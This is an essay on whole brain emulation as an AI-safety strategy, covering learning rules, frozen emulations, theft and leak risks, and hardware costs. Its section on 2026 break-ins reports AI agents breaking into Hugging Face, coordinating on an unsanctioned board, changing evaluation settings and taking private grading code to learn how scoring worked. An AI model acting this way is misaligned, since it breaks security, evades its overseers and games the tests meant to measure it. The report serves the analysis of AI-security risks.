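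In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The mechanism seems to involve two chemical changes in certain neurons. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who recorded these neurons for only a few minutes at a time would be baffled by their behaviour. Byrnes suspects that similar mechanisms help people return to an idea they had that morning, as researchers do all the time.

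His alternative is to work out the brain's learning methods and write them as readable software, then add a particular person's memories and beliefs from a scan. He thinks the brain uses at most a few thousand distinct learning mechanisms, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and those also have to build the rest of the body. His examples are good evidence that recording neurons for a short time isn't enough, but weaker evidence that understanding the whole brain would be easier, since scientists needed decades to understand the oxytocin circuit too.

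The disagreement matters for the restriction because Byrnes would prefer Dalrymple's kind of emulation. If nobody understands how a copy works, nobody can do much with it except run it, and random changes will mostly break it. A project could run many fast copies of a kind and clever person without giving anyone the means to build something worse. Once people understand the software, they can give it ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects a gap of at most a couple of years between the first emulations and other brain-like AI, unless something strange happens. If he is right about what copying requires, the ban on modified emulations would be needed about as soon as faithful ones arrive.

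A member of the workshop's group on low-fidelity emulation suggested avoiding the biology. Researchers would constantly film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, then train a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. This is *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model to reproduce the behaviour of a more expensive one. In the dialogue, Thiergart had discussed a human version that trains a network to predict brain activity. He thought the result could match a person's behaviour but work differently inside and act unpredictably in new situations. That is a serious drawback for a system meant to spend decades on unsolved problems. Such a system might still be good enough for many jobs, which would make it another cheap competitor to faithful emulations.

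### An emulation that cannot learn

Dalrymple wrote in a comment on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* that an emulation made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. A scan records a brain's synapses at one moment, but not the rules by which they change over days. Without those rules, the result is a *frozen emulation*, whose synapses don't change. According to jacobjacob, Dalrymple had said earlier that such an emulation might resemble H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories.

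Byrnes accepted that people can do a lot without changing their synapses, such as picturing an upside-down purple tree and answering questions about it. But he thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was about as good as a human at that kind of thinking. He thought people, unlike GPT-4, could work something out over hours or weeks by building new knowledge on top of old. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it couldn't write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten can. Large numbers of frozen emulations could monitor the internet, but GPT-4 could do that too.

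A defender of frozen emulations asked whether a frozen copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, scanned just before the exam, would do about as well as the student, and guessed that it would. Byrnes wasn't sure, but said the important learning had happened in the months of practice beforehand. The example has also lost some of its force because machine-trained AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

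Notes would help a frozen emulation less than they help one that operators reset. In the earlier calculation, progress stopped after D/ρ days of research, where D was the time between resets and ρ was the time needed to catch up on past work, as a fraction of the time that work took. For a frozen emulation, D is however long it can keep a train of thought going. If that is half an hour and ρ is 2%, progress stops after 25 hours of research.

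A project could get around this if it could divide alignment research into pieces small enough for a worker to finish each one without knowing about the rest. The idea that hard thinking can be split up this way is called *factored cognition*. Dalrymple said that frozen emulations might be enough if it is true, but he was very unsure whether it is. Even then, the project would have to explain why it wasn't giving the pieces to machine-trained AI, which is far cheaper. The obvious reason is trust, since a frozen copy of an honest person can't slowly become dishonest, but that makes it more suitable for Shulman's inspection teams than for research.

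Dalrymple wrote that even if frozen emulations were enough, and engineers could also reproduce how synapses change, he still didn't think "this saves the world". This was partly why he was no longer working on emulation. By the time of the dialogue, he was pursuing what he called a completely different plan at ARIA, a British government research agency.

Several others from the workshop kept working on brain emulation. Niccolò Zanichelli, who had told the workshop he doubted that wiring maps and recordings would allow a faithful reconstruction of a human brain, was lead author of the 2025 report on the state of the field. Michael Andregg, who gave a talk on computing requirements, became chief executive of Eon Systems and announced the virtual fly.

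Jan Kirchner, who attended as an OpenAI researcher, later worked on automating alignment research with machine-learning systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods and data to make models safer. They tested the agents on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the targeted failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also concerns the hope that models that already help build their successors can help align them.

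These results suggest that Byrnes's comparison with GPT-4 overrates frozen emulations, since a project can now use machine-trained AI to look for new training methods. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked. Emulated researchers would be most valuable for problems without such benchmarks, where somebody has to judge whether an argument about a future AI is sound. That judgement develops over years, so a frozen emulation is badly suited to it.

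### Would a hundred years be enough?

Even if the engineers succeed completely and the emulations can learn, one commenter under the dialogue didn't think faster alignment researchers would lead to victory. The commenter guessed that a community of unenhanced researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone when they tried it. The commenter hoped engineers could also make emulations more intelligent.

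In Salamon's example, a four-year lead provided 78 years of research when 5% of the work ran at ordinary speed. That is not much less than a century, so if the commenter is right, a four-year lead might achieve nothing.

The person who asked the question thought a hundred years would probably be enough, if the problem has a solution at all. Others wondered whether the pessimistic guess covered all alignment researchers or only the average ones, and whether a community of copies of Yudkowsky would do better. Someone else asked why the researchers would have to build anything when the century was over, since they could conclude that they had no good answer and keep waiting. A ban that held would allow this, but a project that relied on its lead over rivals would be under pressure to use its best idea before the lead ran out.

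Much depends on whether extra time makes researchers better at rejecting bad ideas. Suppose that 1% of the serious proposals for aligning a powerful AI would work. Reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and, by mistake, 5% of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted proposal is good is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Running everyone a thousand times faster produces an accepted proposal sooner, but that proposal still has only a 15% chance of working. If the researchers use their time to put every proposal through three independent reviews, and build only what passes all three, the chance rises to about 98%. The reviews have to be independent, as with Shulman's inspectors, because if copies of one person did all three, the chance might stay close to 15%.

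So a century could be enough for a varied group that habitually attacks its own work, but nearly useless for a thousand copies of one brilliant person. The pessimist could reply that all humans share some blind spots that no amount of human review would find, and nobody can rule that out. But later generations of scientists have found many of their predecessors' mistakes without being any more intelligent. They usually had experiments to help them, though, and alignment researchers may not be able to run the decisive experiment safely.

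Choosing a varied group would be difficult because the scan kills the volunteer. One sceptic expected the volunteers to be unusual people and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others mentioned astronauts and people already dying of cancer. The sceptic answered that astronauts expect to come home, and that the project could use only volunteers who might contribute to the research, which leaves few to choose from. The sceptic also doubted that any computer available by 2040 could run an emulation quickly, and thought that governments might ignore the researchers' recommendations.

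Yudkowsky raises a related difficulty in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. He suggests that a proposal to leave alignment research to AI fails at the first step if its supporters can't get trustworthy work from an AI that plays a thinker of his ability for a thousand years. A faithful emulation would avoid part of this problem because it would share the original's aims instead of acting them out, but it could still be sincerely wrong after a thousand years.

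Enhancement is supposed to deal with sincere mistakes, but it also modifies the emulation. People trusted the copy because they had known the original for years, and that experience doesn't tell them how the person would behave with ten times as many cortical neurons. The change might improve the person's reasoning without affecting their conscience, or it might not. The project would have to test this, as it would with a new kind of AI, and each round of tests would use up part of its lead.

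Enhancement would also require the project to learn how the brain's software works, because engineers can't deliberately improve a copy that nobody understands. Byrnes would rather people didn't have that knowledge. A rival who obtained it could make emulations more obedient or more productive. The ban on modified emulations would also be harder to defend to other governments if the one project allowed to run emulations were modifying its own.

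The optimist suggested that fast researchers could study enhancement themselves, which seems the best way to attempt it. They could spend subjective decades studying it before changing anyone, and unmodified colleagues could watch the first volunteers. But if the pessimist is right that unenhanced researchers accept plausible non-solutions, they might accept an unsafe enhancement for the same reason. Before modifying anyone's brain, the project could recruit people who think differently, give them better software, and pay them to find mistakes in one another's work.

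## Leaks and theft from a closed emulation project

A rival could avoid scanning anyone by stealing a finished emulation, and it might not even need a finished emulation if it learned how the project models neurons. Either loss could defeat the restriction, even if governments had signed treaties. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg were mainly concerned with finished emulations and the computers that run them. AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that unfinished work is the greater danger because AI developers could use it long before anyone completed an emulation.

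### Why sooner might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. Computers would still be slow, so the first emulations would change the world gradually.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gives some idea of how much the timing could matter. He assumed that emulation requires enough computing power that some project can afford, a scanner that can handle a whole human brain, and the neuroscience to turn a scan into a running model. In each of 100,000 runs, he drew dates and costs at random from ranges he thought reasonable and noted which technology arrived last. Among the runs where emulation arrived at all, it arrived before 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%.

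| Last to arrive | Share of runs | Emulations that $1 million can run at the start | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Between 0.001 and 1 | Plenty of warning from animal emulations |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | A sudden breakthrough |
| Scanning | 8% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | Many copies of a few people |

Sandberg advises readers to treat these figures with great caution because they depend on his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computing prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs and computing power in only 32%.

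Slow computers would also limit what thieves could do. Suppose a gang steals an emulation and has $10 million to spend on hardware. If the hardware to run one emulation at normal speed costs $1 billion, the gang can run it at a hundredth of that speed, and a day's work takes more than three months. If $1 million of hardware can run 1,000 emulations at normal speed, the gang can run 10,000 copies.

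But thieves can keep a stolen file until computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the gang with the slow emulation can afford to run it at normal speed after about 13 years. A project that starts early therefore has to protect its files, including unused old backups, for decades.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. Laboratories would presumably have stored scans of many people by the time anyone could run one. The first emulations might then be of many different people instead of thousands of copies of one, which would make it harder for a single clan to take over.

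This suggestion can conflict with the advice to start early. If researchers build a large archive of scans before neuroscientists can interpret them, the breakthrough may be sudden and may come when computers are already cheap. To get both benefits, researchers would need to scan brains first and then understand the scans, all before hardware becomes affordable. That order is hard to arrange because computers improve for reasons that have little to do with brains.

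Thieves could also target an archive of scans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as largely independent problems. A project could therefore keep its scans and its modelling method in separate buildings, under separate staff, so that a thief would need to get both. But a thief could also take only the scans and wait for someone else to publish a method, and the people scanned would have no say in who ran them.

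### Stolen computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the risk from brain emulation depends on whether owners can protect their computers. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

Computer theft matters more for emulations than for people because an emulation needs only a computer to live and multiply. An emulation that breaks into a machine can run a copy of itself there, and that copy can attack the next machine. Suppose each copy captures an average of R more machines before it is shut down. With R at 0.9, an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches about ten in all and then dies out. With R at 1.1, each generation is 10% larger than the last, and the fiftieth has over 100 times as many copies as the first. A fairly small difference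 in security could therefore decide whether a single escaped emulation became a nuisance or a new power. Attackers could also erase a machine's existing emulations without damaging the hardware.

In the forum post *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a member of the forum of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, highlighted the paper's scenario "The Attacker Always Wins". He added that non-human AI might make matters worse if it arrived first, because it could probably hack or enslave emulations fairly easily. A forum post isn't strong evidence, but the point has become more relevant because capable machine-trained AI has arrived before human emulations.

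The same uncertainty about security affects whether emulation research should be public. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make the technology safer if owners can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour the more optimistic view, so they recommend open scientific methods and free software.

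That recommendation is awkward for the restriction, which depends on one closed project. A closed project makes most sense when ordinary companies can't stop a determined attacker but an exceptionally well-guarded laboratory can. If computers were more secure than that, the project could keep its secrets, but Eckersley and Sandberg would rather it published them. If they were less secure, the project would have good reason to keep secrets but would probably fail.

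### Useful long before it is finished

Like supporters of emulation, Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would be a more or less aligned general intelligence, and that its risks would probably be worth taking. He objects to what researchers have to make first.

A *partial emulation* is a working model of some part or function of the brain, built on the way to emulating the whole brain. A model that accurately predicted one neuron's behaviour over long periods would count, even though it couldn't talk or think. Benson-Tilsen is equally worried about the tools and knowledge that let others build such models. Some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record or compute than others, so researchers will learn to emulate them at different times. He expects that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, and that only a nearly complete solution would be very good. Since research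 projects often stall, he thinks most serious attempts would end in the harmful range.

Bostrom had raised a similar worry about neuromorphic AI. Participants at a 2011 workshop on AI put the chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation at 85%, and very narrowly favored the view that speeding up emulation would increase the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen's version of the worry is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to discover the brain's general principles. A developer could take a model of a piece of cortex, make it much larger and train it as part of an AI system, even if nobody understands how the model works.

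One commenter proposed a cautious sequence, similar to Schons's plan, of emulating a fly, then a mouse, then small primates, and checking each emulation before going on. The commenter thought an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, even if it ran forever. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't worried about the mouse as it stood, but that somebody else could enlarge its cortex and train it for other purposes while the project moved on to primates. The project's checks on its own emulations wouldn't prevent this.

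The commenter also doubted that leaks would matter, since AI companies improve their models quickly without help from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen answered that this undermines the case for emulation too. Emulated researchers are supposed to rescue humanity by doing something that AI can't yet do, so the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes emulated researchers will solve problems that AI can't, but it is weaker against a project that mainly needs trustworthy emulations. An emulated inspector might have no ability that machine-trained AI lacks and still be useful because governments trust the person it copies. Thieves would gain little from taking such an inspector apart.

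It's unclear from history how easily AI developers could use brain models. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which he attributes to neuroscience having made little progress. He may be right, but he has no past case of a partial emulation making AI more capable. The commenter pointed out that engineers can already inspect every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. A complete recording of a brain might be equally hard to learn from. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think a thief needs a theory, because training can improve a component that nobody understands.

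### Filling gaps by training

Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons, to record individual cells throughout a human brain. They suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using this to fill in what scans of larger brains leave out. For some small animals, engineers could also train a model directly on recordings, with few assumptions about the biology.

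Benson-Tilsen objects that it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to be a particular human. A team might copy the fast electrical behaviour of a person's neurons without knowing how the neurons change over several days, then invent a learning rule and adjust it until the emulation does well at its work. The emulation might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then become steadily more alien as it learns by a method no human brain uses, even though its scores on performance tests would improve at every stage.

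A team that used an invented learning rule in its emulation would damage its own safety case, because the emulation would no longer have reliably human values. It would also show AI developers how to combine brain-derived parts with ordinary training. The better the rule worked, the more those developers would want it.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that an emulation could leave out some detail, since simulating every molecule would take far too much computing power. But he thinks the shortcuts that make emulation practical are themselves dangerous. If one model of a neuron, or of a small column of cortex, works throughout the brain, a project can copy it millions of times instead of modelling each piece separately. An AI developer could copy a stolen model in the same way, without needing anyone's brain scan.

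### Could a project keep quiet until the end?

A single well-funded project might try to do everything in secret and publish nothing until it had a complete human emulation. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible. The chances depend on how long the project has to stay silent. Let g be the time between its first partial emulation that AI developers could use and its first trustworthy human emulation. Let d be the time before something important leaks, and e the time outsiders need to turn the leak into dangerous AI. Secrecy succeeds only if

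g < d + e

Suppose the project has 200 staff, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of passing on something important. The first leak then comes after five years on average. If outsiders need another two years, the project has seven years to get from its first useful model to a trustworthy person. With 2,000 staff, it has only two and a half years. Even on Schons's more optimistic schedule, the step from a mouse to a human takes roughly a decade, so g is probably ten years or more. A project that spent tens of billions of dollars would also struggle to operate with only 200 people.

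The project might instead try to avoid learning anything dangerous. With a perfect atomic scanner, it could copy a brain atom by atom and run the copy without extracting any general principles. Benson-Tilsen grants that this is coherent but doesn't think it would work in practice. A real project would need small test models and would have to fill gaps by training. Even if it avoided both, its method would still be worth stealing, because a machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. News that copying works would also encourage others, even if they learned nothing else.

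Byrnes also doubts that copying a brain without understanding it is practical. He says even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a video game from 1972, at normal speed by simulating individual transistors. An emulator runs old games efficiently because its programmers understood what the hardware was doing. If brains are similar, the emulations Byrnes would prefer, which nobody understands well enough to modify, may be too slow to use.

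A project could omit the rules by which neurons learn, since those are probably what AI developers most want. That would leave it with a frozen emulation, which Benson-Tilsen, like Byrnes, doubts would be much more useful than a language model. He allows that racing for a full emulation might be reasonable in one case, where another group has already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms but hasn't yet built powerful AI from them. An emulation project would then have little left to leak.

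### Flourish and the case for wiring maps

At least one company is looking for such algorithms. According to Benson-Tilsen, Flourish has about $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to support "the discovery of the core algorithm". He says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

These groups would be likely to use anything that leaked from an emulation project. They don't need a faithful copy of a person, so a method that failed as emulation might still suit them. Benson-Tilsen rejects the argument that their existence makes emulation research harmless. A talented emulation team could discover something these groups would have missed, and the team's good intentions wouldn't determine how others used it.

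Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulations would probably do harm, though he holds this view weakly and would want to know the details. But he is enthusiastic about mapping the wiring of whole brains, which he has defended since 2023. He thinks AI developers and alignment researchers need different parts of the map.

On his account, the cortex runs a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to copy. A map of the whole brain would add little to what they can already get, because scientists have studied the mouse cortex for decades, published tens of thousands of papers on it and mapped a piece of it in detail. A snapshot of the wiring also would not show how an animal works something out.

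Innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons that do very different things. Byrnes thinks understanding these groups could help researchers design an AI disposed to be kind. Laboratories currently describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 would take 300 years, so he wants a map that would show which groups to study first. He imagines a basic map of the human brain by about 2040 or 2050.

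Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether a project that only mapped wiring would speed up AI, but he expects that publishing a whole map would make partial emulations easier to build. He also distrusts the general form of Byrnes's argument, because many people have accepted a small increase in AI capabilities for what they hoped would be a large gain in safety, and he thinks the results have been bad. He compares the choice to buying a used car. A buyer who can't tell which cars are good should shop elsewhere, even though there may be a good one on the lot. Byrnes thinks this goes too far, because someone still has to examine the actual car.

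They also disagree about how long anyone can delay powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably, but that brain research would keep supplying new algorithms that weaken the delay. Byrnes thinks a worldwide halt to basic AI research is extremely unlikely. He notes that the United States once tried to control exports of an algorithm, but that the controls were ineffective and the government lost in court. He therefore puts more weight on solving alignment, even if that means losing some time.

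Byrnes seems to have the better argument about wiring maps, because he can say which data would be new and who would benefit from them. But his argument doesn't cover a project to build faithful emulations, which must also learn how the cortex changes over hours and years. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both consider that the dangerous part.

### Break-ins and distillation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

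OpenAI also reported an intrusion into its own systems, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). On 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

A closed emulation project would face the same kind of insider, because it would probably depend on many AI agents to trace and model neurons, and those agents would need access to its most sensitive data. A background check, which might exclude a human spy, can't exclude an agent. The agents on OpenAI's research computers also used those machines in place, the danger that worried Eckersley and Sandberg. An intruder who can run an emulation on the project's own hardware doesn't have to copy it elsewhere.

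This evidence is limited because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so its agents had more reason to attack computers than most agents would. Grading code is also far smaller than an emulation and probably less well guarded. The break-ins still make Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative optimism look less justified, though they don't show that securing a computer is impossible. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that unreliable AI tends to favour attackers, which is another reason for doubt. A defender's automated guard might shut down the wrong system, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can try again after a failure.

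Copying can also happen without a break-in. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one US official considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

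American companies are exposed to distillation because they sell their models' answers to the public. A project that used its emulations only for alignment research could publish some papers and keep everything else private, which would give rivals far less to train on, if an emulation can be distilled at all. The restriction's ban on commercial work would help protect the project from distillation, but that protection would weaken if the project began selling its emulations' labour to cover its costs.

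### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

A finished emulation is large enough to make theft inconvenient. If it takes up 10¹⁵ bytes, as Turchin estimates, sending it out would take about three months at one gigabit per second, but less than a day at 100 gigabits per second. A project could therefore limit its outgoing connections and watch for unusually long transfers. It could also keep few copies and require several officers to unlock each file. These measures would not stop an intruder from running an emulation on the project's own computers, so the project would also need to track what those computers were doing.

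The theft of an emulated researcher would be especially dangerous, because the researcher would remember the project's methods. Kidnappers could question a copy, reset it and try another approach until one worked, the same method Salamon's project would use to test candidates for honesty. A decent person who refused 9,999 times might give in on the next attempt. The project could reduce the damage by teaching each emulation only what its job required. Inspectors, for example, wouldn't need to know how to model a neuron, though enhancement researchers would.

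Bandwidth limits would not stop the leak that Benson-Tilsen fears, because a description of how cortical neurons learn might fit in a short document or in the memory of an employee who took a job at Flourish. Locking up the finished emulations would come years too late. The project would have to control what it studied, in what order, and who could combine the results. It might map wiring first and study the learning rules last to keep its most dangerous period as short as possible, which would reduce g in the inequality. It could also pay people well to stay, which might increase d, though no employer can keep everyone for decades.

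The two analyses disagree about publication. Eckersley and Sandberg would publish methods and code if computers can be secured. Benson-Tilsen would consider that a leak in itself, since secure computers don't stop an AI developer from using a published method. He is more persuasive about models of how neurons learn, because they can't be recalled once released. Open research makes more sense for the software that confines emulations and records what they do, since outsiders could find its faults without learning how to build a brain.

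Fidelity tests are harder to divide in this way. Outside examiners would need to see an emulation's internal activity, and detailed results could help them reconstruct the project's models. Shulman's joint inspection teams might test the emulation inside a sealed system and report only whether it passed. But those inspectors would be emulations too, so someone else would have to test the first of them.

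## What emulated researchers would cost under a global pause on AI

Even a project that kept its secrets perfectly would have to pay to run its emulations. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates this cost and concludes that emulated researchers would be slow and extremely expensive. They might be worth having only if a moratorium held back machine-trained AI while engineers built the emulations.

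PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* attributes the memo to djbinder, a LessWrong user. The career on djbinder's forum profile matches that of Damon Binder, a physicist who studies existential risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*. Binder wrote the main text with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and says the ideas are entirely human. Claude did most of the writing in the appendices, which contain the hardware calculations. The arithmetic is mostly correct, but several of the inputs are guesses.

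### Why memory sets the price

Binder starts from a brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. They call hardware needs "radically uncertain". Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

The model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the computer updates all of them 10,000 times a second. Updating a synapse takes about eight operations, so the synapses need

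1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2%. Binder measures hardware in *H100-equivalents*, after the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A brain model can't use the H100's fast circuits for multiplying large matrices. Without them the chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so an emulation running at normal speed would need about 209,000 chips.

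Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of updates to a synapse, no signal has arrived. A better program would update a synapse only when one did. If each neuron fires once a second, this cuts the work on each synapse about 800-fold, from 80,000 operations a second to 100. The overall saving is much smaller, because the program must still update every neuron at every step and send signals between thousands of chips. Binder expects an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, and lower numerical precision doubles that. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic.

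But 5,000 chips couldn't hold the brain. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not. With the variables needed for learning, that takes about 20 bytes per synapse, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

N = (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 20) / (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 42,500 chips

The top of Binder's range is about 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 and the low estimate of 10,000 both assume that engineers delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly without them. Deleting them also produces a simplified emulation, which the restriction is meant to exclude. A high-fidelity emulation would therefore probably need at least 40,000 chips, and about 56,000 if the learning variables require full precision.

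At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An emulation that kept all its synapses would cost at least twice as much.

### Five times human speed

The computer simulates the brain in steps of 100 microseconds, and every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next. To run the brain s times faster than real time, the computer can spend at most 100/s microseconds on each step. If 20,000 chips share the simulation, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step just to update them.

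| Speed-up | Time allowed per step | Time left for signals between chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

Binder concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. Doubling the number of chips would halve the number of neurons on each and might bring the speed closer to ten times human, at twice the price. At 100 times human speed, a message between two chips would take about as long as a whole simulation step, so adding more chips of the same kind wouldn't help. At five times human speed, the four-year lead would give 20 subjective years rather than Salamon's 4,000.

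AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that once memory is the main cost, running an emulation at half speed saves little money. The emulation occupies the same memory for twice as long to think the same thought. A project would do better to run each emulation as fast as it can, then save it to cheap storage and switch it off.

### What else the money would buy

Binder takes the world's stock of AI chips from a forecast made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast is 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. One percent of the 2026 stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 20 emulations at the central estimate of the compute each needs, or 10 at the high estimate. One percent of the 2027 stock could run 50 at the central estimate.

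The same money would buy much more elsewhere. The table assumes that an emulation works 12 of every 24 subjective hours, as Hanson expects, and that a human works 2,000 hours a year.

| Use of about $350 million a year | Result |
|---|---|
| One emulation at normal speed | About 2 person-years of work |
| One emulation at five times normal speed | About 11 person-years |
| Senior staff at $200 an hour | About 876 person-years |
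| A leading AI model on the same 20,000 chips | 1,250 to 2,500 copies running all year |

Binder counts every hour an emulation runs as a working hour, and so finds a smaller gap, with emulated labour costing 40 to 200 times as much as human labour. The gap with AI is larger. A leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation that took three hours at normal speed would cost $120,000. Binder admits some of these comparisons are unfair. For example, future models may need 100 chips each, in which case only 200 copies would fit on the emulation's hardware.

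At these prices, an emulation would have to earn $8,000 per subjective hour just to pay for its own hardware, even at five times human speed. That rules out some of the more ambitious plans. One supporter of emulation, for example, hoped that emulations might earn enough to buy most AI chips, leaving too few for anyone to build a dangerous rival.

The prices are less of a problem for a project that needs only a few trusted people. Twenty emulations would cost about $7 billion a year, which governments could afford if they believed the project might prevent a catastrophe. A moratorium could also make chips cheaper, because companies that had to stop training new models would need fewer of them. If the work depends on one exceptional person's judgement, 876 senior staff cannot replace that person. The low speed-up is a harder problem. If a moratorium holds for 50 years, the living researcher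 and a few good students can do the work at ordinary speed without emulation.

### Distilling a person

Distillation could greatly reduce the price. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. A single H100 runs an ordinary neural network at about that speed. If such a network could replace the emulation, and needed correspondingly little memory, it would cost about $2 an hour instead of $40,000. But matching the brain's abilities is a much lower standard than preserving a particular person.

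Engineers distilling an emulation would learn most from its internal signals. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a separate network to replace each one, and every second of activity would give them a huge amount of data. They would learn far less per hour from the emulation's outward behaviour alone.

Short responses are fairly cheap to record. A million recordings of ten seconds each come to about 2,800 subjective hours. The emulation, running at five times human speed, could produce them in about 560 hours, for $22 million.

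Character is much more expensive to record, because engineers have to see how the person changes. A hundred recordings of one subjective year each would cost about $7 billion, and that may be far too few to show how someone responds to a bereavement or to sudden power. Recording ten subjective years would take two calendar years, however many copies ran in parallel. Binder guesses that engineers could distil the next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that they could distil years of behaviour in a reasonable time. Making a person live through those years to produce training data would also add to the wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe.

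A distilled emulation might therefore pass an interview with the original's closest friends, but after a year of alignment research reach conclusions that the original never would have. It could still do many jobs that take a few minutes.

Binder expects even distilled emulations to lose to machine-trained AI in an unrestricted economy. Evolution could build brains only from what chemistry allowed, and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A network that faithfully copied a brain would copy those inefficiencies. However, if a moratorium stopped progress in machine-trained AI but didn't cover emulations, companies would have a strong incentive to distil one. The moratorium would therefore have to cover distilled emulations as well, though they could run on much less hardware and would be harder to find.

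### How long a pause would have to last

Binder doesn't see how emulations could matter without a moratorium. AI companies would probably have much more capable AI before anyone had an emulation, and the important decisions would already have been made. With a moratorium, the project needs to build its emulations before the agreement collapses.

Binder estimates that this would take at least six months and more realistically over a year, even with very advanced AI doing all the intellectual work:

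| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check the result | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct its wiring | 2 to 4 months |

AI can't speed up some of these steps much. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and the work would probably need at least two batches. Each measurement destroys the neuron. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements the project would need, because no one has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

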